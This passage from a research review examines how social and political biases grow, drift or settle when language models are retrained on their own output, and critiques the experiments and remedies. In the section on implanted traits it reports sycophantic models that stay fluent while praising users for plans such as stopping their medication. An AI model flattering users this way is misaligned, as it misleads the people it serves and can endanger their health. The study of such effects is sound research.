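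The limit applies only to the distance from the human data, so a model can move in either direction. In the same experiment, 23% of the original texts were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's texts. Beam search lowered the model's share to 11.5%. Under the theory, this further drop in toxicity counts as amplification.

### Keeping the earlier data

Under accumulation, developers keep the original human data and add each round's synthetic data to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that this avoids model collapse. They proved for linear regression, a much simpler model than a language model, that the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates but keeps growing when each synthetic dataset replaces the last.

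The toy case shows why this works against drift. Start with *n* human-written engineers and add *n* generated ones per round. The first generated set makes up half the pool, the second a third and the tenth only an eleventh, so chance errors matter less and less. The expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), as a fraction of its value, is

(1/n) × (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) ≈ 0.64/n

over an unlimited number of rounds. Replacement loses more than that in a single round.

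Accumulation is less effective against sharpening. The table shows the share of women among newly generated engineers at a temperature of 0.7, in percent:

| Round | Each set replaces the last | Half of each set is new human data | All data kept, no new human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

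When all the data are kept, the decline slows but never stops, because the original human data make up an ever smaller share of the pool. Over a few rounds, an experimenter could easily mistake this for stability. Taori and Hashimoto's limit is consistent with this, since it requires people to keep adding data, and keeping an old human dataset in the mixture is not enough.

None of this contradicts Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who, as Wang and colleagues note, measured success by the loss on held-out data, meaning how well models predict it. A model could do well on this measure while one small group slowly disappears from its output.

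### A pull towards the model's own tendency

So far, each model has learned only from its data. A pretrained model also has tendencies of its own, and fine-tuning may not erase them. Suppose the base model would make 40% of engineers women if left to itself, and this tendency counts for as much as *k* examples. After training on *n* examples, the new share is

p′ = (n × share in the data + k × 40%) / (n + k)

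With *n* = 70 and *k* = 30, a share of 20% rises to 26%, 30% and 33% over three rounds, while a share of 70% falls to 61%, 55% and 50%. Over further rounds, both approach 40%, so training on the same kind of generated text can raise or lower the share, depending on where it starts. With *n* = 10,000 and the same *k*, the 20% share would rise by only 0.06 percentage points in the first round.

The theory behind how bias changes over repeated rounds is iterated learning, in which each learner studies examples from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Frederic Bartlett used such chains in 1932 to expose people's hidden biases. In a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues, people learned how two quantities were related and passed on examples. Within four generations, the chains had converged on a rising straight line, whatever the starting relationship.

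Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, the beliefs they held before seeing any data. The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and that each picks a conclusion at random, with probability proportional to how likely that conclusion is given the data. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) explains more simply that the information passed along the chain ends up mirroring the learners' minds.

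A prior can be a single moderate value, such as 40%, or a belief that shares are usually lopsided, without favouring either side. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares its results with a prior of the second kind, which Reali and Griffiths used in 2009 to describe human learners. If that prior applied to gender, it would put about 92% of its weight on shares below 5% or above 95%. Convergence to such a prior would produce modal generation, in which nearly all engineers are men in some chains and women in others.

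Ren and colleagues applied iterated learning to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). Guo and colleagues report that Ren's team proved that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's prior biases, provided that the model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as a Bayesian learner would. "Amplification" here means that the model's own tendency increasingly shapes the data, so the measured bias will fall if the data are more biased than the model.

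The theory fits a restarted loop, where every round begins from the same base model, just as every learner in the chain begins with the same prior. A continued loop has no fixed prior because each round begins from the previous model. That model's tendency already matches the data it has just generated, so in the toy case the pull toward the prior disappears, and only drift and sharpening remain.

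Guo and colleagues tested iterated learning with a restarted loop. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight models Llama 2 and Mistral over ten rounds of 50,000 passages, and repeated each condition with five random seeds. One measure was how consistently similar meanings took similar sentence forms. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.41 to 0.31 with natural text and from 0.52 to 0.33 with artificially regular text. Lower temperatures and smaller datasets made the changes happen sooner.

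The similar endpoints are consistent with convergence to a prior, but the evidence is limited. Both starting values were above the endpoint, so the test can't show whether a low value would have risen. The measure also increased for three rounds before it fell, which a simple pull toward the prior can't explain. Sharpening from the default sampling settings (temperature 0.8 with nucleus sampling) could account for some of the decline. The study measured grammar and sentence structure, not social bias.

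### Telling the mechanisms apart

A falling share of women in one run is compatible with every mechanism described here. Experimenters can separate them by changing one condition at a time:

| Mechanism | Several runs from the same start | More personas per round | Sampling at a temperature of 1 | Runs from different starting shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Different directions | Much slower | Continues | Either group can vanish |
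| Sharpening by sampling | Same direction | No change | Stops | Whichever group is larger grows |
| Sharpening by training | Same direction | Depends on the cause | Continues | Whichever group is larger grows |
| Pull towards the base model | Same direction on average | Usually slower | Continues | Shares converge |

Comparing runs that start from different shares is especially useful for telling a pull from sharpening. If the bias falls in a run that starts high and rises in one that starts low, that is strong evidence of a pull, because sharpening would drive the two runs apart.

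A flat result is harder to interpret because mechanisms can cancel out. If the toy model samples at a temperature of 0.7, the data contain 12.1% women. With a 30% pull towards a base tendency of 40%, the next model's share is 0.7 × 12.1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 20.5%, which is almost where it started even though both effects are strong. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can detect this by recording, in each round, the share of women in the training data, in the trained model's probabilities and in the personas it writes. A gap between the first two comes from training, and a gap between the last two comes from sampling.

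Whether bias appears to grow, drift or settle also depends on what is counted. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image generators on pictures of clothes and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The number of female engineers among generated personas could likewise hold steady while their descriptions became less true to life.

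Zhang and colleagues also tried to forecast the outcome of a loop without running it. They trained models for single rounds on datasets with different mixes of common and rare examples, measured what each model generated, and combined the results mathematically. They used this method to forecast the risk that ten small models of two-dimensional data would lose most of a rare group's core after six rounds. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of the models, and by 16.4 points for the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing from round to round. The method could use single-round experiments on personas to predict the effects of repeated training, but language models may behave more like the tenth model, particularly in a continued loop, where the weights change every round.

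## Experiments with models retrained on their own text

Researchers have tested repeated training on biographies, news articles and artificially implanted traits, with conflicting results. Gender gaps widened when a small model was trained on biographies it had written, and a political slant grew in GPT-2. Most traits held steady or faded in a study of newer and larger models. Researchers in another experiment fed a model's output back to it as prompts, without retraining it, and concluded that bias settles at a level that depends on the model.

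### Five rounds of biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* reports the experiment closest to synthetic personas. It uses Bias in Bios, a corpus of about 300,000 human-written professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. Each biography is labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Some professions have about 1,000 biographies and others more than 100,000, so the team took the same number from each, 27,752 in total. They did not balance the genders. In the test data, about 91% of the nurses are women and 90% of the rappers are men.

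The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has only half a billion weights. The team first trained it on the human-written biographies (round 0). In each of the next five rounds, they discarded the previous training text and used biographies from the latest model instead. They generated these in two ways:

- **Seeded text** starts with the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and the model writes the rest.
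- **Few-shot text** comes entirely from the model. The prompt names a profession and includes three real biographies as examples.

About half of each seeded biography is still human writing, and an opening such as "She received her BS degree" already states the person's gender. The seeded loops therefore mostly test how a model describes men and women, rather than how many of each it invents. The paper does not count the men and women in the generated text.

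The team ran both kinds of text through a continued loop and a restarted loop. They tested the models on about 19,600 real biographies, asking for a choice between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The score is the root mean square of the equal-opportunity gaps for the 28 professions, so large gaps dominate and their direction doesn't matter. The table gives this score in percentage points, along with a control in which the model kept training on the human biographies:

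| Round | Continued, seeded | Continued, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 | – |

(The control stops a round earlier because the paper counts the first training on human text as one of its five rounds.)

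All 20 results from models trained on generated text are higher than every result from the control, so the generated text probably widened the gap. But much of the increase came in the first round, when the gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points. Over the next four rounds, it grew by another 3.5, 2.5 and 0.4 points in three of the loops and shrank by 2.9 in the fourth. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models inherit bias in a single round than that the bias grows steadily from round to round.

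### Whether fairness fails first

The paper's main claim is that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. Those signs include falling scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to medicine, and rising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

The first round of the continued loop with seeded text fits the claim. The gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely moved, from 42.1% to 42.0%. But over the next two rounds, the MMLU score fell by 6.4 points while the gap did not change. By round 5 the score was 32.1%. The paper calls the model's general performance "comparatively stable", which is generous, because random guessing gives about 25% and the model had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

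Perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the same loop, but the team calculated it on each round's own training data. A model's text usually becomes more predictable with each round, so a falling value doesn't mean the model is getting better at predicting human writing. Perplexity also fell in the control, from 16.1 to 12.0, as the model saw the same biographies repeatedly.

The control further weakens the claim about timing. After four extra rounds of training on human text, its MMLU score was 34.6%, almost as low as the 33.8% in the continued loop with seeded text. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from training a tiny model on nothing but biographies, which makes it weak evidence about collapse caused by generated text. The likelihood gap between women's and men's biographies grew almost as much in the control (from 0.093 to 0.103) as in the continued loops (to 0.106).

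However, the same comparison gives better evidence for the concern behind the claim. The two models had nearly the same MMLU score, but the one trained on generated text had an equal-opportunity gap of 20.4 points, compared with 12.6 for the other. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this difference.

In the continued loop with few-shot text, the gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell back to 13.5. The fall was not a recovery, because the MMLU score dropped to 24.6%, the level of guessing, and accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%. For attorneys, the gap between men and women went from 20.5 points to 43.8 and then to 0.2. A gap close to zero can mean that the model has begun to give everyone the same answer.

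The paper's other measures moved in different directions. In the continued loop with seeded text, the CrowS-Pairs score moved slightly towards neutral, from 57.8 to 55.6. The SoFA score, which measures how much the likelihood of a stereotype varies with the group it mentions, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The team didn't report either score for the control, so continued training alone might explain the rise in SoFA.

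### A few professions and a lot of noise

Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps in that loop. By round 5, the model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 20.5. The alternative answer for attorneys was "paralegal", so the model was increasingly mistaking female attorneys for paralegals. It also recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9.

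These two gaps fit the paper's conclusion that the loop reinforces existing associations, but others don't. The paper lists interior designers as another example, though their gap rose from 30 points to 49 and then fell to 21. The gap for physicians rose from 5 points to 44 and then fell to 12 in successive rounds.

Some of this is probably chance. In the first round, the continued and restarted loops should be the same experiment if both start from the model trained on human text. The paper is inconsistent about whether the restarted loop starts from that model or from the original Qwen model. With few-shot text, the first-round likelihood gaps are identical in both loops for all 28 professions, which suggests a shared starting point.

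With seeded text, though, the two versions' first-round results are very different. Among people who worked as models, one version recognised men 46 points more often and the other recognised women 19 points more often. If those runs also shared a starting point, random variation alone moved one profession's gap by 65 points and the overall score by 1.7. The paper reports no repeated runs that could show whether this happened.

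The comparison between the two loops therefore gives only mixed support to the paper's conclusion that restarting partly mitigates the damage. With seeded text, the restarted loop ended with a slightly smaller gap than the continued one (17.9 points against 19.4). With few-shot text, it ended with a much larger gap (18.9 against 13.5), although the continued model had by then lost most of its ability. Restarting protected general ability much more clearly, with final MMLU scores of 39% and 37%, compared with 32% and 25% for the continued models.

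### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues ran a longer loop on political news. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. To produce the next dataset, they cut the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the same model further on these continuations, and ran this continued loop for ten rounds. A classifier trained on published ratings of media outlets sorted the generated articles into left, centre and right.

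GPT-2 already leaned right before any fine-tuning. The classifier labelled 47.9% of its articles centrist, 46.8% right-leaning and only about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%, and it climbed further after round 2. The share rose under all three generation methods: always taking the most likely token, beam search and nucleus sampling. All three favour likely text, so sharpening could explain the rise, and the experiment had no run with unrestricted sampling to rule this out.

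The political labels from the later rounds are weak evidence because the text had become incoherent. One article from round 10 consists largely of the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. The version from round 4 was repetitive but readable, and it praised the president as a man of action, whereas the original NBC News article had analysed his electoral dilemma.

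### Three remedies and two verdicts

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of stopping the slant from growing, all with the most likely token at each step:

- **Overfitting**, with five times as many passes over the data, slowed the growth at first but failed in later rounds and made the text worse.
- **Preservation** added a random 10% of the real articles to every round.
- **Accumulation** kept all the earlier datasets, including the real articles.

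Successive versions of the paper give different impressions of the last two strategies. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that both worked well against bias amplification and model collapse, but warned that they might fail if the original data were biased. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they report that bias amplification persists even when model collapse is under control. In a summary by Holistic AI, a company where several of the team work, they write more bluntly that none of the three strategies stopped the bias from growing.

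The detailed results in the May 2025 revision don't support such a broad statement. Wang and colleagues keep the original finding and report that, after ten rounds, 41.9% of articles were right-leaning with preservation and 42.7% with accumulation, down from 54.5% at the start of the loop. They also add a second experiment, which began with 1,518 centrist articles instead of a balanced set. With preservation, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They did not test accumulation in this setting.

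So the original finding holds for a balanced starting dataset, but preservation didn't stop the bias from growing when the dataset was one-sided. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the reference distribution. All the training articles were centrist, so as the model's share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, its distance from the human data shrank from 27 points to 12, while its distance from an equal political split grew. Preservation pulls a model towards the human text, so it can't remove a bias that the text already has. Real biographies in which nine in ten nurses are women would likewise pull generated nurses towards that ratio.

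Wang and colleagues also argue that bias and collapse have separate causes inside the model. They compared the weights of 9,216 neurons across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. In the 2025 revision, 3,243 neurons were correlated with political slant and 1,033 with text quality, and 389 belonged to both groups. They treat this overlap as limited, but it is no smaller than chance would predict, since two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons. The correlations also can't establish that any neuron causes either problem.

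### Traits that mostly fade

Both of these experiments used very small models and reported a single run for each set-up. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, used newer models with up to 70 billion weights and trained more than a thousand versions. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.) They gave each model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples:

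- mystical bliss
- superstitious faith in luck
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- misanthropy
- pessimism about NVIDIA's shares
- "misalignment", in the form of reckless advice

The model then generated new text, and the team trained the next model on it. Most of these loops were restarted loops. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each model showed its trait, from 1 to 100, based on the model's answers to 12 questions. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in round 4 or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than the first model's.

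In one set of experiments, models with 1 to 32 billion parameters generated free-form documents to imitate pretraining on web text at a small scale. A trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials (4%). The clearest growth occurred with just 30 generated documents per round, and the same traits held steady or faded with 50.

Fine-tuning on chat answers was just as unpredictable. Faith in luck grew when the team used 24 examples to implant it and 30 or 40 generated answers per round, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by round 6. With larger datasets of 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at roughly the same level, and in a longer test it lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

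The team then reran cases in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds. When they kept the first model and repeated everything after it, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in one of 170. That low figure is only partly reassuring, because models acquired hopelessness and sycophancy only within a very narrow range of dataset sizes, so a retrained first model often had no trait to amplify.

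### When preferences push in one direction

Traits grew much more reliably with preference training by DPO. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, before it had any trait. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. When the weights carried over from one round to the next, faith in luck and bliss grew under a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs.

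Roe and colleagues also restarted DPO from the initial model in every round, and the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but its scores still levelled off after the second round.

Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning copies the previous model and loses something each time. DPO instead trains the model to be more like its predecessor and less like the initial model. Every round changes the model in the same direction, and these changes accumulate when the weights carry over. The DPO penalty on drifting doesn't prevent this, because it measures each round's change only against the previous model, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

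Carrying the weights over does not by itself make hopelessness grow. In the reruns that kept the first model, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 attempts with a continued loop and 20 of 30 with a restarted one. A continued loop on generated documents produced no growth. The danger seems to come from combining continued weights with a training signal that always points the same way. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build directly on each other.

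Growth usually damaged the text as well. The luckiest model from ordinary fine-tuning answered mostly in lucky emojis, which any user would notice. DPO did less damage, and the judge still rated most answers coherent, although sentences became much shorter. Sycophancy is harder to spot because some models that became more flattering remained fluent while they praised users for plans such as stopping their medication.

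### Repeated prompting without retraining

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, fed a model its own output without changing its weights. They started with 50 instructions, such as a request to describe the responsibilities of a nurse, and had Google's Gemma-2-2b-it write five new ones from each. After three generations, they had 6,250 instructions. They repeated the process with three sets of starting instructions, which had low, medium and high levels of stereotyping.

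Two scores measured the bias. The first is the share of instructions whose embeddings are much closer to the average embedding of either the male or the female starting instructions than to the other. The second is the share of gendered instructions in which a pronoun and an occupation match a stereotype.

| Starting instructions | Embedding score, start to end | Pronoun score, start to end |
|---|---|---|
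| Low bias | 0.080 to 0.109 | 0.200 to 0.342 |
| Medium bias | 0.180 to 0.134 | 0.467 to 0.579 |
| High bias | 0.273 to 0.203 | 0.542 to 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude from the embedding score that the model's bias has an equilibrium of about 0.11 to 0.13, rising if it starts lower and falling if it starts higher. The distance between the low and high sets did halve, which is consistent with a pull towards the model's own tendency. But the high set ended at 0.203, far above the proposed equilibrium. It was still falling and might have reached that range eventually, but three generations are too few to tell.

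The evidence for the upward half of the pattern is thin. A score of 0.080 means that four of the 50 starting instructions were biased, and the rise to 0.109 is equivalent to about one and a half more. All 6,250 final instructions descend from those 50, so they add less certainty than their number suggests.

The sets also converge on the pronoun score, but at a much higher level. On the medium set, the embedding score falls by 26% while the pronoun score rises by 24%, so a researcher using only one of them would report that bias fades or grows depending on the score they chose.

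### Gender-swapped data

The same study tested three ways of changing the generated data. Contrastive augmentation pairs each gendered prompt with its opposite, so that "male nurse" and "female engineer" also appear. Filtering removes strongly stereotyped instructions. The third adds neutral instructions to check whether any benefit comes merely from more data.

To compare them, Kattamuri and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether an instruction was associated with men or women, and used the difference between the two predicted probabilities as a bias score. Swapping cut this score from 0.424 to 0.005 for the low-bias set, from 0.140 to 0.009 for the medium one and from 0.057 to 0.039 for the high one. They report an average reduction of 91%, which compares the average scores before and after swapping. The mean of the three separate reductions is 75%. Filtering helped the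 low-bias set, doubled the score for the medium one and made no difference to the high one. Adding neutral instructions didn't help on average.

This score probably doesn't measure stereotyping. Without any remedy, the least stereotyped starting set had by far the worst score and the most stereotyped had the best. The score may mostly reflect whether the data contain equal numbers of male and female examples, which swapping guarantees. Swapping also raised the embedding score, though not by a statistically significant amount. No language model was trained on the swapped data, so the study can't show whether swapping would stop a loop.

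There is still a good argument for gender-swapping. If every finished biography appeared once with a woman and once with a man, words such as "warm" could no longer indicate gender. They still can when the data merely contain equal numbers of men and women. Kattamuri and colleagues swapped the gender in the prompts instead. Swapping it in the finished text would be the stronger remedy, because a model may still describe a male nurse differently from a female one.

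### Which differences could explain the split

The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| Experiment | Model size (weights) | What carries over | Text per round | What it measures | Result | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.5 billion | Data, or data and weights | About 28,000 biographies | Gender gap in recognising professions | Rose in round 1, then mixed | None reported |
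| Political news | Small (GPT-2) | Data and weights | 1,518 articles | Share of right-leaning articles | Grew without remedies | None reported |
| Implanted traits, ordinary fine-tuning | 1 to 70 billion | Mostly data only | Often 30 to 1,000 texts | Trait score from a model judge | Mostly steady or fading | 340 reruns of selected cases |
| Implanted traits, DPO | 4 billion in the main example | Data and weights | Often about 100 answers | Trait score from a model judge | Usually grew | Many settings |
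| Repeated prompting | 2 billion | Text only | 250 to 6,250 instructions | Embedding and pronoun scores | Depends on the score | None reported |

**The type of loop** explains less than the emphasis on it in these papers suggests. Continuing from the previous model's weights made a decisive difference under DPO but little or none in the other tests on implanted traits. For the biographies, the direction of the effect depended on the kind of text. GPT-2's slant grew in a continued loop, but Wang and colleagues didn't run a restarted loop for comparison.

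**Model size** is a possible explanation, but nobody has run the same loop on the same social bias in both small and large models. The clearest growth outside DPO appeared in the smallest models, but those experiments also used different data, traits and measures. Hopelessness could also grow in a model with 70 billion weights, and in the single-round study by Li and colleagues, the salary gap generally widened as Qwen3 models got larger.

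The amount of data probably explains much of what happened to the implanted traits. With about 30 examples per round, traits rose in some runs and vanished in others, while larger datasets gave stable outcomes. This pattern fits drift, but such drift is a poor explanation for the biographies, where the gap was wider than in the control in every loop despite nearly 28,000 texts per round.

**The origin of the trait** may matter most. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the initial model lacked or showed only weakly, so restarting each round from that model tends to make them fade. Models acquire gender stereotypes in pretraining, so restarting would help sustain them instead. GPT-2's rightward slant was also present before any fine-tuning. This difference in origin would explain why implanted faith in luck faded while the gap for female attorneys persisted, but no experiment has tested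 it by putting an implanted trait and an existing stereotype through the same loop.

The choice of measure also affects whether a result counts as amplification. The 15-point threshold for implanted traits was high enough to exclude noise in the judge's scores, but it would also miss slow growth of two or three points a round over the first several rounds. The biography experiment used no threshold, so a rise from 13.2 to 17.9 could count as amplification without any estimate of how much the score varies between identical runs.

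The reruns by Roe and colleagues illustrate this risk. If they had published only their first successful run on luck, it would have looked like a dramatic case of amplification, but none of 20 attempts with the same first model reproduced it. The biography result is more reliable than a single run because all four loops ended above the control, but the differences between those four could easily be due to chance.

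Repeating the experiment would take little computing power by the field's standards. Ten runs of each of the four loops would mean 200 short training runs of a model that fits on one chip. If researchers also counted how many of the few-shot biographies were about men and how many about women, they would learn whether that balance changes along with the model's ability to recognise them.

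## How selection and user feedback change the loop

In most of the experiments described so far, each model trained on whatever the previous one wrote. Companies instead discard text that scores badly on a quality filter, keep the answers users like, and collect the most prompts from the people who use the product most. Each of these steps favours some text over other text, which can make a bias grow or shrink.

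In the toy case, the source model makes 20% of its engineers women. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the men's biographies but only 80% of the women's. Women's share of the training data drops to 18% after one round and 7% after ten. A filter that favoured women's biographies by the same margin would raise their share to 45% after ten rounds. A filter can favour men's biographies even if its designers never considered gender. For example, it might reward long lists of technical skills, which the model writes more often for men.

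### When a group stops using the model

If a model serves one group badly, people in that group may use it less. The company then collects fewer of their prompts, and the next model may serve them even worse. This is performative feedback, in which a model changes people's behaviour and that behaviour shapes later training data.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this process. (They are a different team from the Wang, Wu and colleagues who retrained GPT-2 on political news.) Their loop has five steps:

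1. Train a first model on human-written text from two groups.
2. Test it on equal numbers of examples from each group.
3. Reduce the worse-served group's share of the next round's prompts.
4. Have the model answer those prompts.
5. Train the next model on the answers, in either a continued or a restarted loop.

In the experiments, the third step followed a fixed schedule regardless of the test results, because the team had no data on how real users react. The simulation can therefore show what happens when a group withdraws, but not whether bad service would cause it to withdraw.

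In the main test, the models continued news articles. Right-leaning articles represented the better-served group and left-leaning ones the worse-served group. The first training set had 3,000 right-leaning and 2,000 left-leaning articles. (The paper's main text reverses these numbers, but the stated 40% starting share for left-leaning articles matches the counts given here.) The left-leaning share fell to 22% by round 3, while the total stayed at 5,000. After each round, the model continued 1,000 test articles, half from each side, and a classifier measured the share of continuations that leaned right, which would be about 50% for an unbiased model.

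As a control, the team ran the same schedule with human-written continuations. The table shows the percentage of right-leaning continuations from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Round | Continued, generated text | Continued, human text | Restarted, generated text | Restarted, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| 1 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 60.9 |

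In the continued loop, the right-leaning share rose by 15.5 points with generated text and by 3.9 with human text. Most of the growth therefore came from training on generated text, and the shrinking supply of left-leaning articles can explain only a small part. Restarting reduced the rise with generated text to 9.0 points, compared with 5.0 with human text. As in the experiment on biographies, much of the increase came in the first round.

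A further test with Llama 2 7B casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that feedback speeds up the growth of bias in continued loops. After three rounds, 70.6% of continuations leaned right when the team reused the same prompts, and 74.0% did when it used fresh prompts and shrank the left-leaning share. With fresh prompts and a constant left-leaning share, the figure was 74.6%, so the fresh prompts, or chance, could account for the whole 3.4-point difference. When the left-leaning share started at 20% instead of 40%, shrinking it changed the result by only 1.5 points.

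The experiment helps narrow down the mechanism. The team sampled the training text at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, so sharpening by sampling can't explain the growth, though it could have in the GPT-2 experiment. Either training itself strengthened the slant, or the models were drifting towards a tendency they already had. But the test continuations used the most likely token at each step, which may make the slant look larger than it would in sampled text.

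In a second task, creative-writing prompts fell from 20% of the data to none, and the models' preference for non-creative answers grew. Both tasks define groups by type of text rather than by author, so they are only indirect evidence about personas.

### Why a shrinking gap can be bad news

The third task was solving maths problems, with easy ones from Chinese school exams and hard ones from international olympiads. The measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between the two groups, which shrank over the rounds. Overall accuracy also fell.

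Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and after several rounds it solves 50% and 25%. The gap has narrowed from 40 points to 25 because accuracy fell more on easy problems, but users with either kind of problem are worse off. A company that tracked only the gap would report progress, so it also needs to track accuracy on each kind of problem.

Wang and colleagues found that one kind of bias rose while another fell. This can happen because a slant in what a model writes can grow as the model gets worse, whereas an accuracy gap tends to close as performance approaches zero.

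Feedback that shifted the mix towards easy problems slowed the decline of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model but accelerated that of the 7-billion-parameter version. The team suggests that larger models are more sensitive to changes in the data, but two models are too few to establish this.

### Keeping old data or choosing better answers

Accumulation slowed the growth of the slant on the news task but didn't reverse it, as the theory of sharpening would predict. On the creative-writing task, its results were close to those with human data. In the GPT-2 experiment, accumulation brought the slant below its starting level, which Wang and colleagues did not see. The original data probably explain the difference. The GPT-2 articles were politically balanced, but 60% of the articles here leaned right, so keeping them couldn't bring a model back to an even split.

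The team's own remedy has two parts. First, the model writes at least four answers to each prompt, and a program scores them:

score = fluency + 3 × match

The fluency score ranges from 0 to 1. The match score is +1 if the answer is similar enough to the article's real continuation, and −1 otherwise. The program also keeps extra answers to the disadvantaged group's prompts, to make up for the prompts that group no longer supplies.

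This remedy worked best of the five on the news task, in both types of loop, and second best, after accumulation, on the creative-writing task. But it needs a human-written continuation for every prompt, and a developer who had those could train on them directly. A score that didn't depend on a human answer would make it more useful, and Wang and colleagues designed it so that developers can substitute other rules. They warn that badly chosen rules could introduce new biases.

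The choice of which answers to prefer seems to matter more than the training method. In a small test with DPO, the team marked the more fluent answers as better. The right-leaning share fell slightly in the continued loop, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the text became more fluent. By contrast, implanted traits had grown under DPO when the preferred answers always came from the newest model.

Using another model's text also changed the loop. In one version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote most of the training data for a smaller Qwen model, which wrote a fifth itself. Qwen's right-leaning share still rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in the first round of the continued loop, but then drifted down to 67.4%. This is consistent with the idea that a model can inherit a slant from any synthetic text, but that the slant builds up only when the model trains mainly on its own text.

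### Chains of image generators and classifiers

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a chain of image generators, each on pictures from the previous one. They also trained a chain of classifiers, each on the newest generator's pictures with labels from the previous classifier. A persona pipeline would have the same structure if one model wrote the biographies and another labelled them.

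Their best-known result comes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos. The classifiers had to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive. In fewer than ten rounds, accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the generated pictures.

That group was men, who made up 42% of the original photos. The researchers decided which group to call disadvantaged after seeing the chain's results, so the experiment can't show that disadvantaged groups are especially likely to vanish. A classifier also had to judge the gender of increasingly degraded faces. With another set of faces, FairFace, the pictures deteriorated badly but the balance between groups held. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict which group will come to dominate.

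Labels alone can carry bias from one round to the next. In another experiment, the generator stayed the same, and each new classifier trained on labels from the previous one. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy still fell by 10 to 15% over 40 rounds, and the gaps between colour groups widened.

A developer could easily miss this decline. When the researchers compared each classifier with its predecessor instead of with the original data, accuracy appeared nearly 100% and the gaps close to zero. On one digit dataset, the gap between successive classifiers stayed below 6 points on average, while the gap against the original data grew to more than 20. Developers therefore need to keep a fixed set of human data for testing, even if they no longer train on it.

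### Correcting the balance during training

Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy called STAR, which tries to balance every batch of training examples. For a batch of 100, it might draw 125 candidates and use classifiers to sort them into four categories, such as men and women with and without a favourable label. It then tries to take 25 from each category. If the pool contains only five examples of a category, STAR takes those five and fills the remaining places at random. The pool is limited to represent the limited resources available for finding more examples.

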